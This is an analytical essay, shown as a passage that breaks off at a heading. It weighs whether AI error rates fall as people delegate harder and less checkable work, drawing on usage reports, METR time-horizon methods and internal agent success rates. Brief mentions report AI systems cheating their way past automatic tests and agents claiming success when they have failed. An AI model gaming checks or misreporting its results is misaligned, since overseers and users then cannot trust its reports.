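Even a failed attempt leaves a record that later attempts can start from. The first patient to receive a human heart transplant, in 1967, lived for 18 days. Most of the patients who followed over the next year or two also died quickly, but surgeons learned from their deaths that the main obstacle was the body's rejection of the new heart. Better drugs eventually controlled rejection. The operation is now routine, and about nine patients in ten survive the first year.

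AI could shorten this process considerably. Surgeons learn partly through years of their own practice, but a company can give every copy of a system what one copy learned. Juggins accepts that written records spare later learners some failures. According to the accumulation argument, if the records spread fast enough, people would suffer from each kind of mistake roughly once.

They still suffer for it, so this mechanism charts problems through the errors that Juggins predicts. It also requires somebody to find out how each attempt ended. Transplant surgeons knew within days or weeks. Where outcomes stay unclear, people can learn little even from a large archive of attempts.

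### What has to come from observation

The main objection to this is that some knowledge must be learned from the world. Juggins gives the example of late nineteenth-century physicists, who could not have derived quantum mechanics from mathematics alone.

The history mostly supports Juggins. In October 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the radiation that a hot body emits at each frequency by fitting new infrared measurements. Two months later he justified it by assuming that energy comes in discrete units. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, write instead that Planck was responding to a contradiction inside classical theory, which implied that a hot body would radiate infinite energy, and that the available data did not yet point to discrete units. Their account would give thought alone a larger role than Juggins allows, but Planck had the measurements and the formula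 that fitted them before he had the explanation.

The reply is that a better reasoner needs fewer observations. By 1900 physicists had already recorded several other effects that quantum theory later explained, including the lines in the spectrum of hydrogen and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, but they did not produce a full quantum mechanics until 1925. A better reasoner might have taken less time, although it is hard to say how much of the delay came from slow thinking and how much from waiting for new experiments.

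General relativity is a better case for the reply, because Einstein had so little data to work from. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed, so part of the evidence already existed. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses the same case to argue that language models lack an ability discovery requires. Einstein's starting assumptions could not be extrapolated from such scarce data, and nobody can deduce a starting assumption, so Zahavy argues that discovery also takes the ability to invent a new explanation. Balani and Panda recount one response, that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction. However, Feynman started from quantum field theory, which rested on decades of experiments. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI physically consistent models of the world, so even this objection is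 compatible with the simulation mechanism.

Researchers have begun to test the question directly by training models only on old texts. 张 reports on one such model, limited to material from before 1900, that was given a description of the photoelectric effect. It mostly failed, but it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. These models learn from much less text than the leading systems do, so their failures are weak evidence about what the leading systems could do. Successes are also hard to interpret, because later material can slip into the training data. This happened with a model that was supposed to know nothing after 1930 but sometimes answered questions about the 1950s.

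The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the boldest version of the reply, which the blogger titotal quotes and examines. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. That qualification matters because, near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam can record. The superintelligence might arrive at both theories by reasoning, but it could not detect the difference between their predictions in the video.

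Reasoning can greatly reduce the need for observation. Suppose 1,000 explanations are equally plausible, and each experiment gives a yes or no answer. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, while designing each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations takes 10. Even a more intelligent researcher cannot guarantee the answer in fewer without finding a reason to discard some explanations beforehand or an experiment with more than two outcomes.

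AI systems are already becoming more efficient at experimentation. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much experimental computing a system needs to match the best human expert on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The efficiency of leading models doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. These experiments run on computers and end in a score, so progress may be slower where experiments involve treating patients or changing laws.

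A narrower but still substantial version of Juggins's objection remains. Some problems depend on facts that nobody has recorded, and some of those facts take years to appear. A better reasoner will make fewer mistakes on such problems, but it will still make some.

### A question of relative speed

Both sides can accept all four mechanisms and still disagree about the result, because it depends on whether problems become charted faster than people assign new ones. A simple model makes this clearer. Let d be the length of the task that people assign, and h the length at which the system succeeds half the time, which is its time horizon. Suppose the chance of success is:

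**p = 1 / (1 + d/h)**

| Change | d | h | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1 hour | 2 hours | 67% |
| Both grow fourfold | 4 hours | 8 hours | 67% |
| Only h grows fourfold | 1 hour | 8 hours | 89% |
| d doubles and h grows fourfold | 2 hours | 8 hours | 80% |
| d grows eightfold and h grows fourfold | 8 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

The success rate depends only on the ratio of d to h, so a fourfold improvement can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what users do with the improvement. A different curve would change the percentages but not this conclusion, as long as it too depended only on the ratio.

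The two quantities may also be linked. The delegation threshold is 33% for tasks that nobody else can do and that can safely wait, so on this curve a sensible user hands over any such task up to twice as long as h. If tasks are spread evenly over all lengths up to that limit, the system succeeds 55% of the time on average, however large h becomes. This constant average is a numerical version of Juggins's incompetence gap, and it requires an endless supply of longer tasks. If nobody has work that takes more than two hours, the average success rate rises from 55% to 89% as h grows from one hour to eight.

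Length is only a stand-in for how charted a task is. Translating a thousand-page manual takes months but is well charted, while a judgment that takes minutes may have no reliable feedback. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Even the researchers' preferences don't show which project would have succeeded. A system may therefore have a long time horizon on charted work and a short one on uncharted work. If those horizons were 16 hours and one hour, it would succeed on 89% of two-hour charted tasks and 33% of two-hour uncharted ones.

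A second model counts kinds of task directly. Suppose the number of new kinds that people assign grows by a fraction g each year, and a fraction c of the uncharted kinds becomes charted each year. If people also keep using the old kinds, the uncharted share settles at g / (g + c). With g at 20% and c at 50%, that share is 29%. If feedback is scarce and c is only 10%, it is 67%. If people add the same number of new kinds every year, so that g is zero, the share shrinks towards nothing. For the opposing position to hold, people can therefore keep finding new uses for AI, but the number they find each year must stop growing, or charting must be much faster than that growth.

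### What each side has to show

| Issue | For errors to remain common | For errors to become rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people assign | The uncharted share of AI work grows as systems improve | The share stays small, or problems become charted faster than new ones arrive |
| How errors change | Error rates on uncharted work fall slowly | They fall nearly as fast as on charted work |
| Whether feedback can be made | Many important outcomes stay hidden or arrive late | Systems can build trustworthy tests for most problems |
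| Whether the system knows its limits | Systems answer confidently where they are unreliable | Systems recognise such tasks and test, decline or pass them on |

If uncharted tasks stay below 1% of all tasks, they add less than one percentage point to the overall error rate, even if the system gets every one wrong. A system that recognised every uncharted task could also keep its error rate low by declining them all, but it would then give people no help with the problems they have the least experience with.

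## What work the most capable systems are actually given

One view is that people mostly delegate work they can check, so even the strongest systems stay on charted problems and on hard ones with checkable answers. Overall error rates would then fall as systems improve, because the uncharted share of their work would not grow. The other two views, that errors will stay common and that they will become rare, both depend on people giving capable systems uncharted problems in some quantity.

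### Delegating what can be checked

Whether delegating work to an AI saves time depends largely on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write some code and five minutes to explain it to an AI. If checking the result takes ten minutes, delegation saves 45 minutes. But if the programmer has to work through the whole problem again to check it, that takes another hour, and delegation loses five minutes. A better AI doesn't change this until the programmer trusts it enough to skip the check.

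Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). They said they preferred to give AI tasks that were easy to verify, self-contained, boring or low in stakes, such as throwaway research code. They kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

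The staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. According to the delegation formula, people should accept a low chance of success on work that nobody else would do, so this 27% is a natural place to look for uncharted problems. Some of it was exploratory, and one researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem. But most of the examples were dashboards, documentation, tests and small tools. Work often goes undone because it isn't worth a person's time, even when people know how to do it.

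Anthropic's staff are unusual users, and the company has since replaced the models they were using. Their answers weren't anonymous, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. The third view also has problems that a better survey wouldn't solve. Whether a task is checkable depends on who checks it. One security engineer recalled Claude proposing something clever but dangerous, as a talented junior engineer might. Seeing the danger took experience, and a less experienced user could have approved the same proposal and believed they had checked it. Some staff worried that delegating so much coding would erode the skills they needed to supervise it. If so, people may keep delegating work they think they can check after they have lost the ability to check it.

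Trust can also replace checking. Another engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had used at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Drivers soon find out whether a route was good, so their trust is based on feedback. The danger is that people will extend the same trust to work where they get no such feedback. Many of the staff said the limit of what they would delegate kept changing.

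### Signs that harder work follows capability

Anthropic's staff gave Claude Code, the company's programming agent, more complex work over the course of 2025. Anthropic analysed 200,000 transcripts of their use of it in February and August, and rated each task's complexity from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for work that would take an expert weeks or months. The average rose from 3.2 to 3.8. An example of a task at 3.2 was finding out why a Python program couldn't import a module, and one at 3.8 was building and tuning a cache, which stores frequently used data for quick access. Design and planning grew from 1.0% of transcripts to 9.9%, even though staff said they mostly kept such work for themselves. Anthropic cautions that teams may simply have begun using Claude Code for different parts of their work.

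Customers' work changed in the same direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The average session's value, estimated from the price of similar jobs on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. It also rose by roughly a third or more for building, operating and fixing software each, so people were bringing more valuable jobs of the same kinds as well as switching kinds.

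People still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do in these sessions, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. In making the planning decisions, a person may turn an open-ended problem into a well-defined one before the AI starts work. This division of labour fits the third view, because the AI can be given longer and more valuable tasks while a person keeps the least charted part.

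OpenAI has published similar data on Codex, its agent for programming and other office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated how long requests would take an experienced person, using a 0.1% sample of individual accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The share of active users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated to take eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

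These figures classify each user by their most demanding request, so they would rise if people just used Codex more often. If everyone sent the same number of requests, and each request had the same small chance of being long, users would have to send 2.8 times as many requests to account for the rise at the one-hour mark, but 14 times as many to account for the rise at eight hours. No single increase in use explains both, so the requests probably grew longer. This is only a rough check, because real users differ a great deal. Day-long requests may still be rare. For someone who sends 20 requests a month, a 25.6% chance of sending at least one day-long request means that about one request in 70 is that long.

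The Next Web points out that the Codex paper has no data on whether output quality improved. The paper is therefore evidence of what people ask for, but not of how often they get it. Another industry study, Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, has a similar limit. It reports that better models increased demand for AI among developers at 500 companies that used the programming tool Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026, but greater demand doesn't necessarily mean harder work.

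OpenAI's researchers have early access to very capable systems. *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post from OpenAI, describes them delegating longer and higher-level tasks over the year. Agents' output grew in every category of research work between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small units of text that models produce. This probably understates planning, because choosing an experiment may take one sentence while the code to run it takes thousands of lines. Even so, people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

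However, researchers don't seem to wait until agents are reliable. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Delegating such tasks can still make sense when a researcher can recognize a failed attempt and try again, which is the low-threshold case in the delegation formula.

### Stronger models and better-paid work

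Another way to test the premise is to compare models that were available at the same time. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer service, and a million from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software. All took place in February 2026, when Opus was the strongest class of model Anthropic offered.

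Users chose Opus, the strongest model, more often for tasks that better-paid workers normally do. For each extra $10 in a task's hourly wage, Opus's share of use rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points through the API. Its share would therefore be 7.5 points higher on Claude.ai, and 14 points higher through the API, for a task that normally pays $80 an hour than for one that pays $30. This preference is fairly mild. Paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 51% of their tasks overall and 45% of educational ones, so it also did a lot of ordinary work.

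In the June report, Opus use differed much more by product. Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work (Anthropic, 2026). The report also found that conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third and had 1.53 times as many turns. Users generally stayed involved in the most valuable work.

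Users who send better-paid work to a stronger model may only be dividing up the tasks they already had, as a router does. Only changes over time can show whether tasks are getting harder overall, and on Claude.ai the average task recently became easier.

### Average tasks and extreme ones

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average hourly wage associated with tasks on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90. The schooling needed to understand a user's request fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the estimated time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes, from roughly three hours. Anthropic attributes much of the decline to casual users who asked about sports results or the weather, and to programmers who moved their work from Claude.ai to the API. Personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations.

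Longer-standing users nevertheless brought harder tasks. For each additional year since a person had signed up, their requests required almost one more year of schooling to understand. The average value of tasks can fall even while existing users bring more valuable ones. If ten users raise their average from $50 to $52, and five newcomers arrive with tasks worth $40, the overall average drops to $48. The harder requests from longer-standing users don't prove that individuals bring harder work as they gain experience, because Anthropic compared different people rather than following the same ones, and users who found Claude disappointing may have left.

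Arrivals of this kind can produce an assignment effect in reverse. Anthropic (2026) found in its January Economic Index report that Claude successfully completed 78% of requests for help with everyday life, but only 61% of requests for software development, in data from November 2025. If 7% of all conversations switched from software to everyday life, the overall success rate would rise by 1.2 percentage points even if the model did not improve. A company whose product becomes popular with the general public may therefore see its error rate fall faster than its models improve.

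Averages can also barely change while the most ambitious uses change quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, with little change over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

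The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed, and that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them. If so, people give models less demanding work than they could do, and that work could keep getting harder for a while even if models stopped improving.

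The most extreme assignments hardly affect any average. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. Few tasks are harder, though a solution to this one can be checked. Friar also notes that people on individual ChatGPT plans had tried about twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as in their first month. Most of these tasks were presumably new only to the person trying them.

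### Oversight and reversibility

On the third view, people will also keep watch over what they delegate and avoid mistakes they can't undo. For its autonomy study, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its API, each a single action such as editing a file or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Nearly half came from software engineering. The riskier groups of actions included moving reactive chemicals in laboratories and retrieving patients' medical records, though Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from tests.

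These figures give the third view some support, but less than they might seem to. The 73% is an upper bound, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Also, even if few actions are irreversible, a long task may include at least one. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a 100-action task would have a 55% chance of including one or more. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in particular jobs, such as handling customers' emails.

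Work can also be easy to undo but hard to check. An agent could write a flawed plan for responding to a new disease using only edits to a document, which anybody could undo. But people will undo those edits only if they notice the flaw. Reversible actions may even encourage people to delegate uncharted work, by making failure seem less serious.

Human involvement was also lowest on the most complex tasks, where the third view might lead one to expect the most. People were involved in 67% of calls on these tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest, such as changing a line of code. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

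Data from Claude Code support the second explanation. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something went wrong. Claude also stopped to ask them questions.

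Users may also be less involved in highly complex work when they can test the result at the end. Anthropic's examples of such work are writing a compiler, which translates a program into instructions a computer can run, and finding an unknown security flaw in software. A user can compile some programs or try to exploit the flaw, and so has less need to supervise every step. The third view is compatible with lower involvement on tasks like these, because it requires only that people can check the result. Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take considerable effort.

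### How users choose what to bring

Usage data also reflect people's guesses about what will work. In its January report, Anthropic compared Claude's success rate, as judged by Claude itself, with the time a person would need for each task. Through the API, the rate fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on those of five hours or more, passing 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai it fell more slowly, and would reach 50% only at about 19 hours if the trend continued beyond the data.

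People on Claude.ai could divide a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way, while the API data consisted of single exchanges, so the fivefold difference between the services was not a fivefold difference in Claude's capability. Suppose a task has ten steps and Claude gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task correctly 35% of the time on its own, but 60% if the user catches and fixes half its mistakes. Some of the success on long tasks is therefore due to the user, who must be able to recognise a wrong step.

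Users also hold back tasks they expect the AI to fail. Suppose an AI would succeed on 40 of 100 five-hour tasks. If users recognise 30 of the 60 it would get wrong and do those themselves, it succeeds on 40 of the 70 it receives, or 57%. A newer model would succeed on 55 of the 100, but users trust it more and hold back only 5 of the 45 it would get wrong, so it succeeds on 55 of 95, or 58%. The success rate in the usage data barely changes, even though it would rise by 15 points on a benchmark of all 100 tasks.

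Anthropic likewise sees no guarantee that a better model would score higher on its own measure, because users may respond by bringing harder versions of similar tasks. The evaluation organisation METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same set of tasks. It found that Sonnet 4.5, one of the Claude models available at the time, had a 50% success rate on tasks about two hours long.

### What complexity and wages leave out

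None of these measures shows how novel a task is. The cache given as an example of 3.8 complexity would take some skill to build, but programmers have been building caches for decades. Dentists earn high wages for filling teeth by well-established methods. Prices on a freelance marketplace are also biased towards charted work, because clients can only advertise jobs they can describe.

The closest thing to a measure of novelty is Claude's estimate of whether users could have done a task without it. In Anthropic's November 2025 data, Claude estimated that they could have done 96% of everyday life tasks and 82% of software development tasks, so most of this work must have had a method that the user already knew or could find. By February, the estimate for Claude.ai as a whole had fallen slightly. We would expect a fall if people were bringing less charted problems, but a task that one user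 cannot do may be routine for a specialist.

Anthropic also sorts conversations using O*NET, a United States government catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. Almost every task in the February 2026 sample had appeared in an earlier one, and far fewer were new than in the previous report. But O*NET lists work that people already do for a living, so the classification can only match an unprecedented request to the nearest existing task. The drop in new tasks therefore doesn't establish that people are running out of new uses for AI, a trend that would support the case for errors becoming rare.

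Privacy rules also hide rare work. In its January report, Anthropic grouped requests by subject but left out any group with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, a kind of request that makes up 0.04% of use would account for about 400, too few to be listed separately. A hundred such kinds would make up 4% of use. If these requests were uncharted and Claude got 80% of them wrong, they would account for 3.2 percentage points of its overall error rate.

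Researchers could look for uncharted work without publishing the requests. They could rate real conversations on the atypicality scale that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed for test questions, and estimate how soon anyone would find out whether each answer was right. Repeating this for successive models would show directly whether the uncharted share of AI work is growing.

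## Whether errors on hard and unfamiliar tasks fall as models improve

If people give better systems harder work, the overall error rate depends on how quickly errors fall within each class of task. Errors have fallen quickly on hard tasks whose answers can be checked. There is far less evidence about uncharted tasks, partly because nobody can score a test without knowing the right answers.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

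METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method in more detail.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, or asks experts for an estimate where it has no reliable timing. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated its way to a pass. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is:

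**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)**

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When b is 1, this is the curve used earlier to compare the growth of assigned tasks with the growth of ability.

When t equals h, the formula gives 50% whatever h is, so a model with a 40-hour horizon fails half of all 40-hour tasks, just as a model with a one-hour horizon fails half of all one-hour tasks. How often a model fails in use therefore can't be worked out from its horizon alone, because it also depends on how long its users' tasks are. A longer horizon does imply fewer failures on tasks of a given length. With b at 1, a 40-hour horizon means 80% success on ten-hour tasks and 99% success on tasks of about 24 minutes. The 24-minute figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take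 many more tasks, all very short.

A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, giving it five attempts at each task will raise its success rate from 50% to about 66%, provided someone can recognise a success. Further attempts will barely help, because it always fails on the remaining third.

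### A longer horizon, less precisely known

Horizons have grown very quickly. In January 2026, the longest that METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

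Cotra, who works at METR, gives several reasons for such a wide interval. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had only guessed how long many of them would take a person. Opus 4.6 also passed so many of the tasks that few were left to show where its limit lay. METR later warned that it could not reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours with those tasks.

METR released new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6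 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

Measurement gets harder as models improve, for reasons that apply to uncharted problems generally. To find where a strong model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that take people days or weeks. Timing several experts on each task is expensive, and some of them will fail at it. If the tasks are also open-ended, somebody has to judge the answers, and good judges may disagree.

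An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much METR's results depend on its assumptions. Allowing for uncertainty in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The people METR times, however, don't know the project and probably take longer than someone who does that work every day, which makes the tasks look longer and the models more capable.

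The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of that time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the recent growth in time horizons has been in the range where longer tasks are harder, so it isn't an artefact of the two-to-30-minute range.

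### Success on the work that staff delegate

Benchmark tasks are tidier than many of the tasks people give AI at work. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates for two ranges of task length.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
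| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between March and October, the failure rate fell from 77% to 54% on the shorter tasks and from 87% to 65% on the longer ones. If researchers had delegated only the shorter tasks in March and only the longer ones in October, the failure rate would still have fallen by 12 points, so improvement would have outweighed a doubling in task length.

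By a rough estimate, the tasks researchers typically request would have had to become about three times as long within seven months to cancel the improvement and keep the failure rate flat. This estimate treats the two ranges as three-hour and six-hour tasks and uses the curve above with b set to 1. Both March figures then imply a horizon of about 54 minutes, and the October figures imply 2.6 and 3.2 hours. The growth in day-long requests to Codex suggests that an increase this large is possible.

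Tasks of similar length can still differ in type, and success varied greatly by type, from 79% for monitoring training runs, where an agent watches a model being trained and deals with problems, to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers started delegating more monitoring, the success rate would rise even if agents didn't improve. In OpenAI's September data, monitoring increased notably between January and August. But at those two success rates, 43 of every hundred tasks would have to switch from writing such code to monitoring to produce the whole 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks. A smaller shift probably helped, while better agents account for most of the gain.

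OpenAI's agents are improving at a similar pace to METR's trend, since the rough conversion implies a doubling every four to five months, but their level of performance is far lower. Agents that could complete half of week-long tasks would rarely fail on three-hour tasks, yet OpenAI's agents failed on more than half of the three-hour tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons at 80% reliability from models' scores on a general capability index, then compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's own 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes, and it grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers having to choose tasks that a computer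 can mark, which favours clearly defined work over the messier work people do in practice.

Part of the gap probably comes from differences in measurement. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company may estimate the time its own experienced staff would need. The same work might count as eight hours at METR and two at OpenAI. Real requests can also be vague, or impossible for anybody. Even so, a 40-hour horizon does not show that agents can do 40-hour office jobs, and METR cautions against reading it that way. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of using automatic tests.

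Anthropic's internal data show the same trend as OpenAI's. In a study of agent autonomy, the company reported that Claude Code's success rate on staff's most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff intervened less often. Anthropic didn't give the rates, so we can't tell how far failures fell. A rise in success from 10% to 20% would cut failures only from 90% to 80%, while a rise from 40% to 80% would cut them from 60% to 20%. If the most challenging tasks were also harder by December, the doubling understates the improvement.

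Neither company's results mean that agents are ready to work unsupervised. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Such a pass mark fairly tests whether a model could replace someone, but it can hide a lot of progress by models that still fall short.

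### Tasks whose outcome nobody could establish

For OpenAI's September figures, which cover January to July, an AI classifier judged whether each attempt at a task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded attempts whose outcome was uncertain. It also left out chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which could remove rare kinds of work.

This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing, but it removes the tasks that matter most here, because the more uncharted a task is, the less likely it is to be counted in the success rate. A program repaired by an agent soon runs or crashes, but a researcher who asks an agent to recommend a research direction may not know for a year, if ever, whether the advice was good.

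An invented example shows how much this could matter. Each row describes 100 tasks.

| | Tasks with known outcomes | Success on these | Tasks with uncertain outcomes | True success on these | Published success rate | True success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier model | 90 | 50% | 10 | 20% | 50% | 47% |
| Later model | 60 | 65% | 40 | 25% | 65% | 49% |

The later model is better at both kinds of task. The published rate rises by 15 points, but the true rate rises by only two because people have started giving the model work that nobody can score. In this example the assignment effect is large, and the published figures don't measure it.

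Publishing the share of uncertain outcomes would let readers put bounds on the true success rate. If a company reports 50% success and excluded one task in ten as uncertain, the true rate must lie between 45% and 55%. If it excluded four in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A rising share of uncertain outcomes would also suggest that people were delegating less-charted work, though it could just mean that the classifier had more trouble with long sessions. Asking agents whether they succeeded would not resolve the uncertainty, since they sometimes report success when they have failed.

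Benchmarks also exclude uncharted work through their choice of tasks. METR's original tasks had to be self-contained, well specified and scorable by software, so they could not show whether models are improving just as quickly on other work.

### Whether novelty and checkability matter beyond length

If novelty and checkability affect how often AI fails, models should do worse than their time horizons predict on tasks that are unusual or hard to check. A researcher tested this on METR's tasks by having GPT-5.4 enter each task's working environment and score the task on about 25 yes-or-no factors. These included whether the task resembled what models see in training, whether an agent could check its own score with little effort, and whether known approaches were enough to solve it.

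The researcher then compared four models' success on each task with what their fitted curves predicted for a task of that length. Suppose a model's curve predicts 60% success on three-hour tasks, but the model succeeds in every attempt at one of them. That task is 40 percentage points easier for that model than its length suggests. If checkability matters, tasks like this should tend to be easy to check.

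The factors that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Only one factor, whether known approaches were sufficient, had a statistically significant effect, and only barely, on one of three measures.

This is weak evidence that novelty and checkability don't matter. Every task in the set came from software or a related field and had an automatic score, so the tasks varied too little in checkability to show much of its effect. The researcher had also checked only some of GPT-5.4's ratings, and a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of how familiar a task is. The researcher still believed that AI is much stronger at some kinds of task than others. Their best guess was that models do well when a task is close to their training or lets them improve an answer in small steps,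 and that they struggle to invent new approaches.

Comparisons over a wider range of tasks suggest that checkability does matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. AI companies have concentrated on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to tackle without external tools. But it had only about a year of earlier data for that test, and companies had not focused their training on working without tools, so the strangeness of the problems may not explain the result.

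METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These failures are striking in models that can finish a week of programming, but each is a single measurement, which can't show a trend. Models that produce no useful designs this year might produce many next year. They could also improve steadily without anyone noticing if designs only count as useful once they pass the same high bar.

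In OpenAI's results, agents did worst at writing the code that serves models, even though software engineers can test such code. The difficulty may lie in fitting it into a large existing system, where it has to be fast as well as correct. Being able to check work helps AI companies train a model and users catch its mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will succeed.

### From easy problems to hard ones

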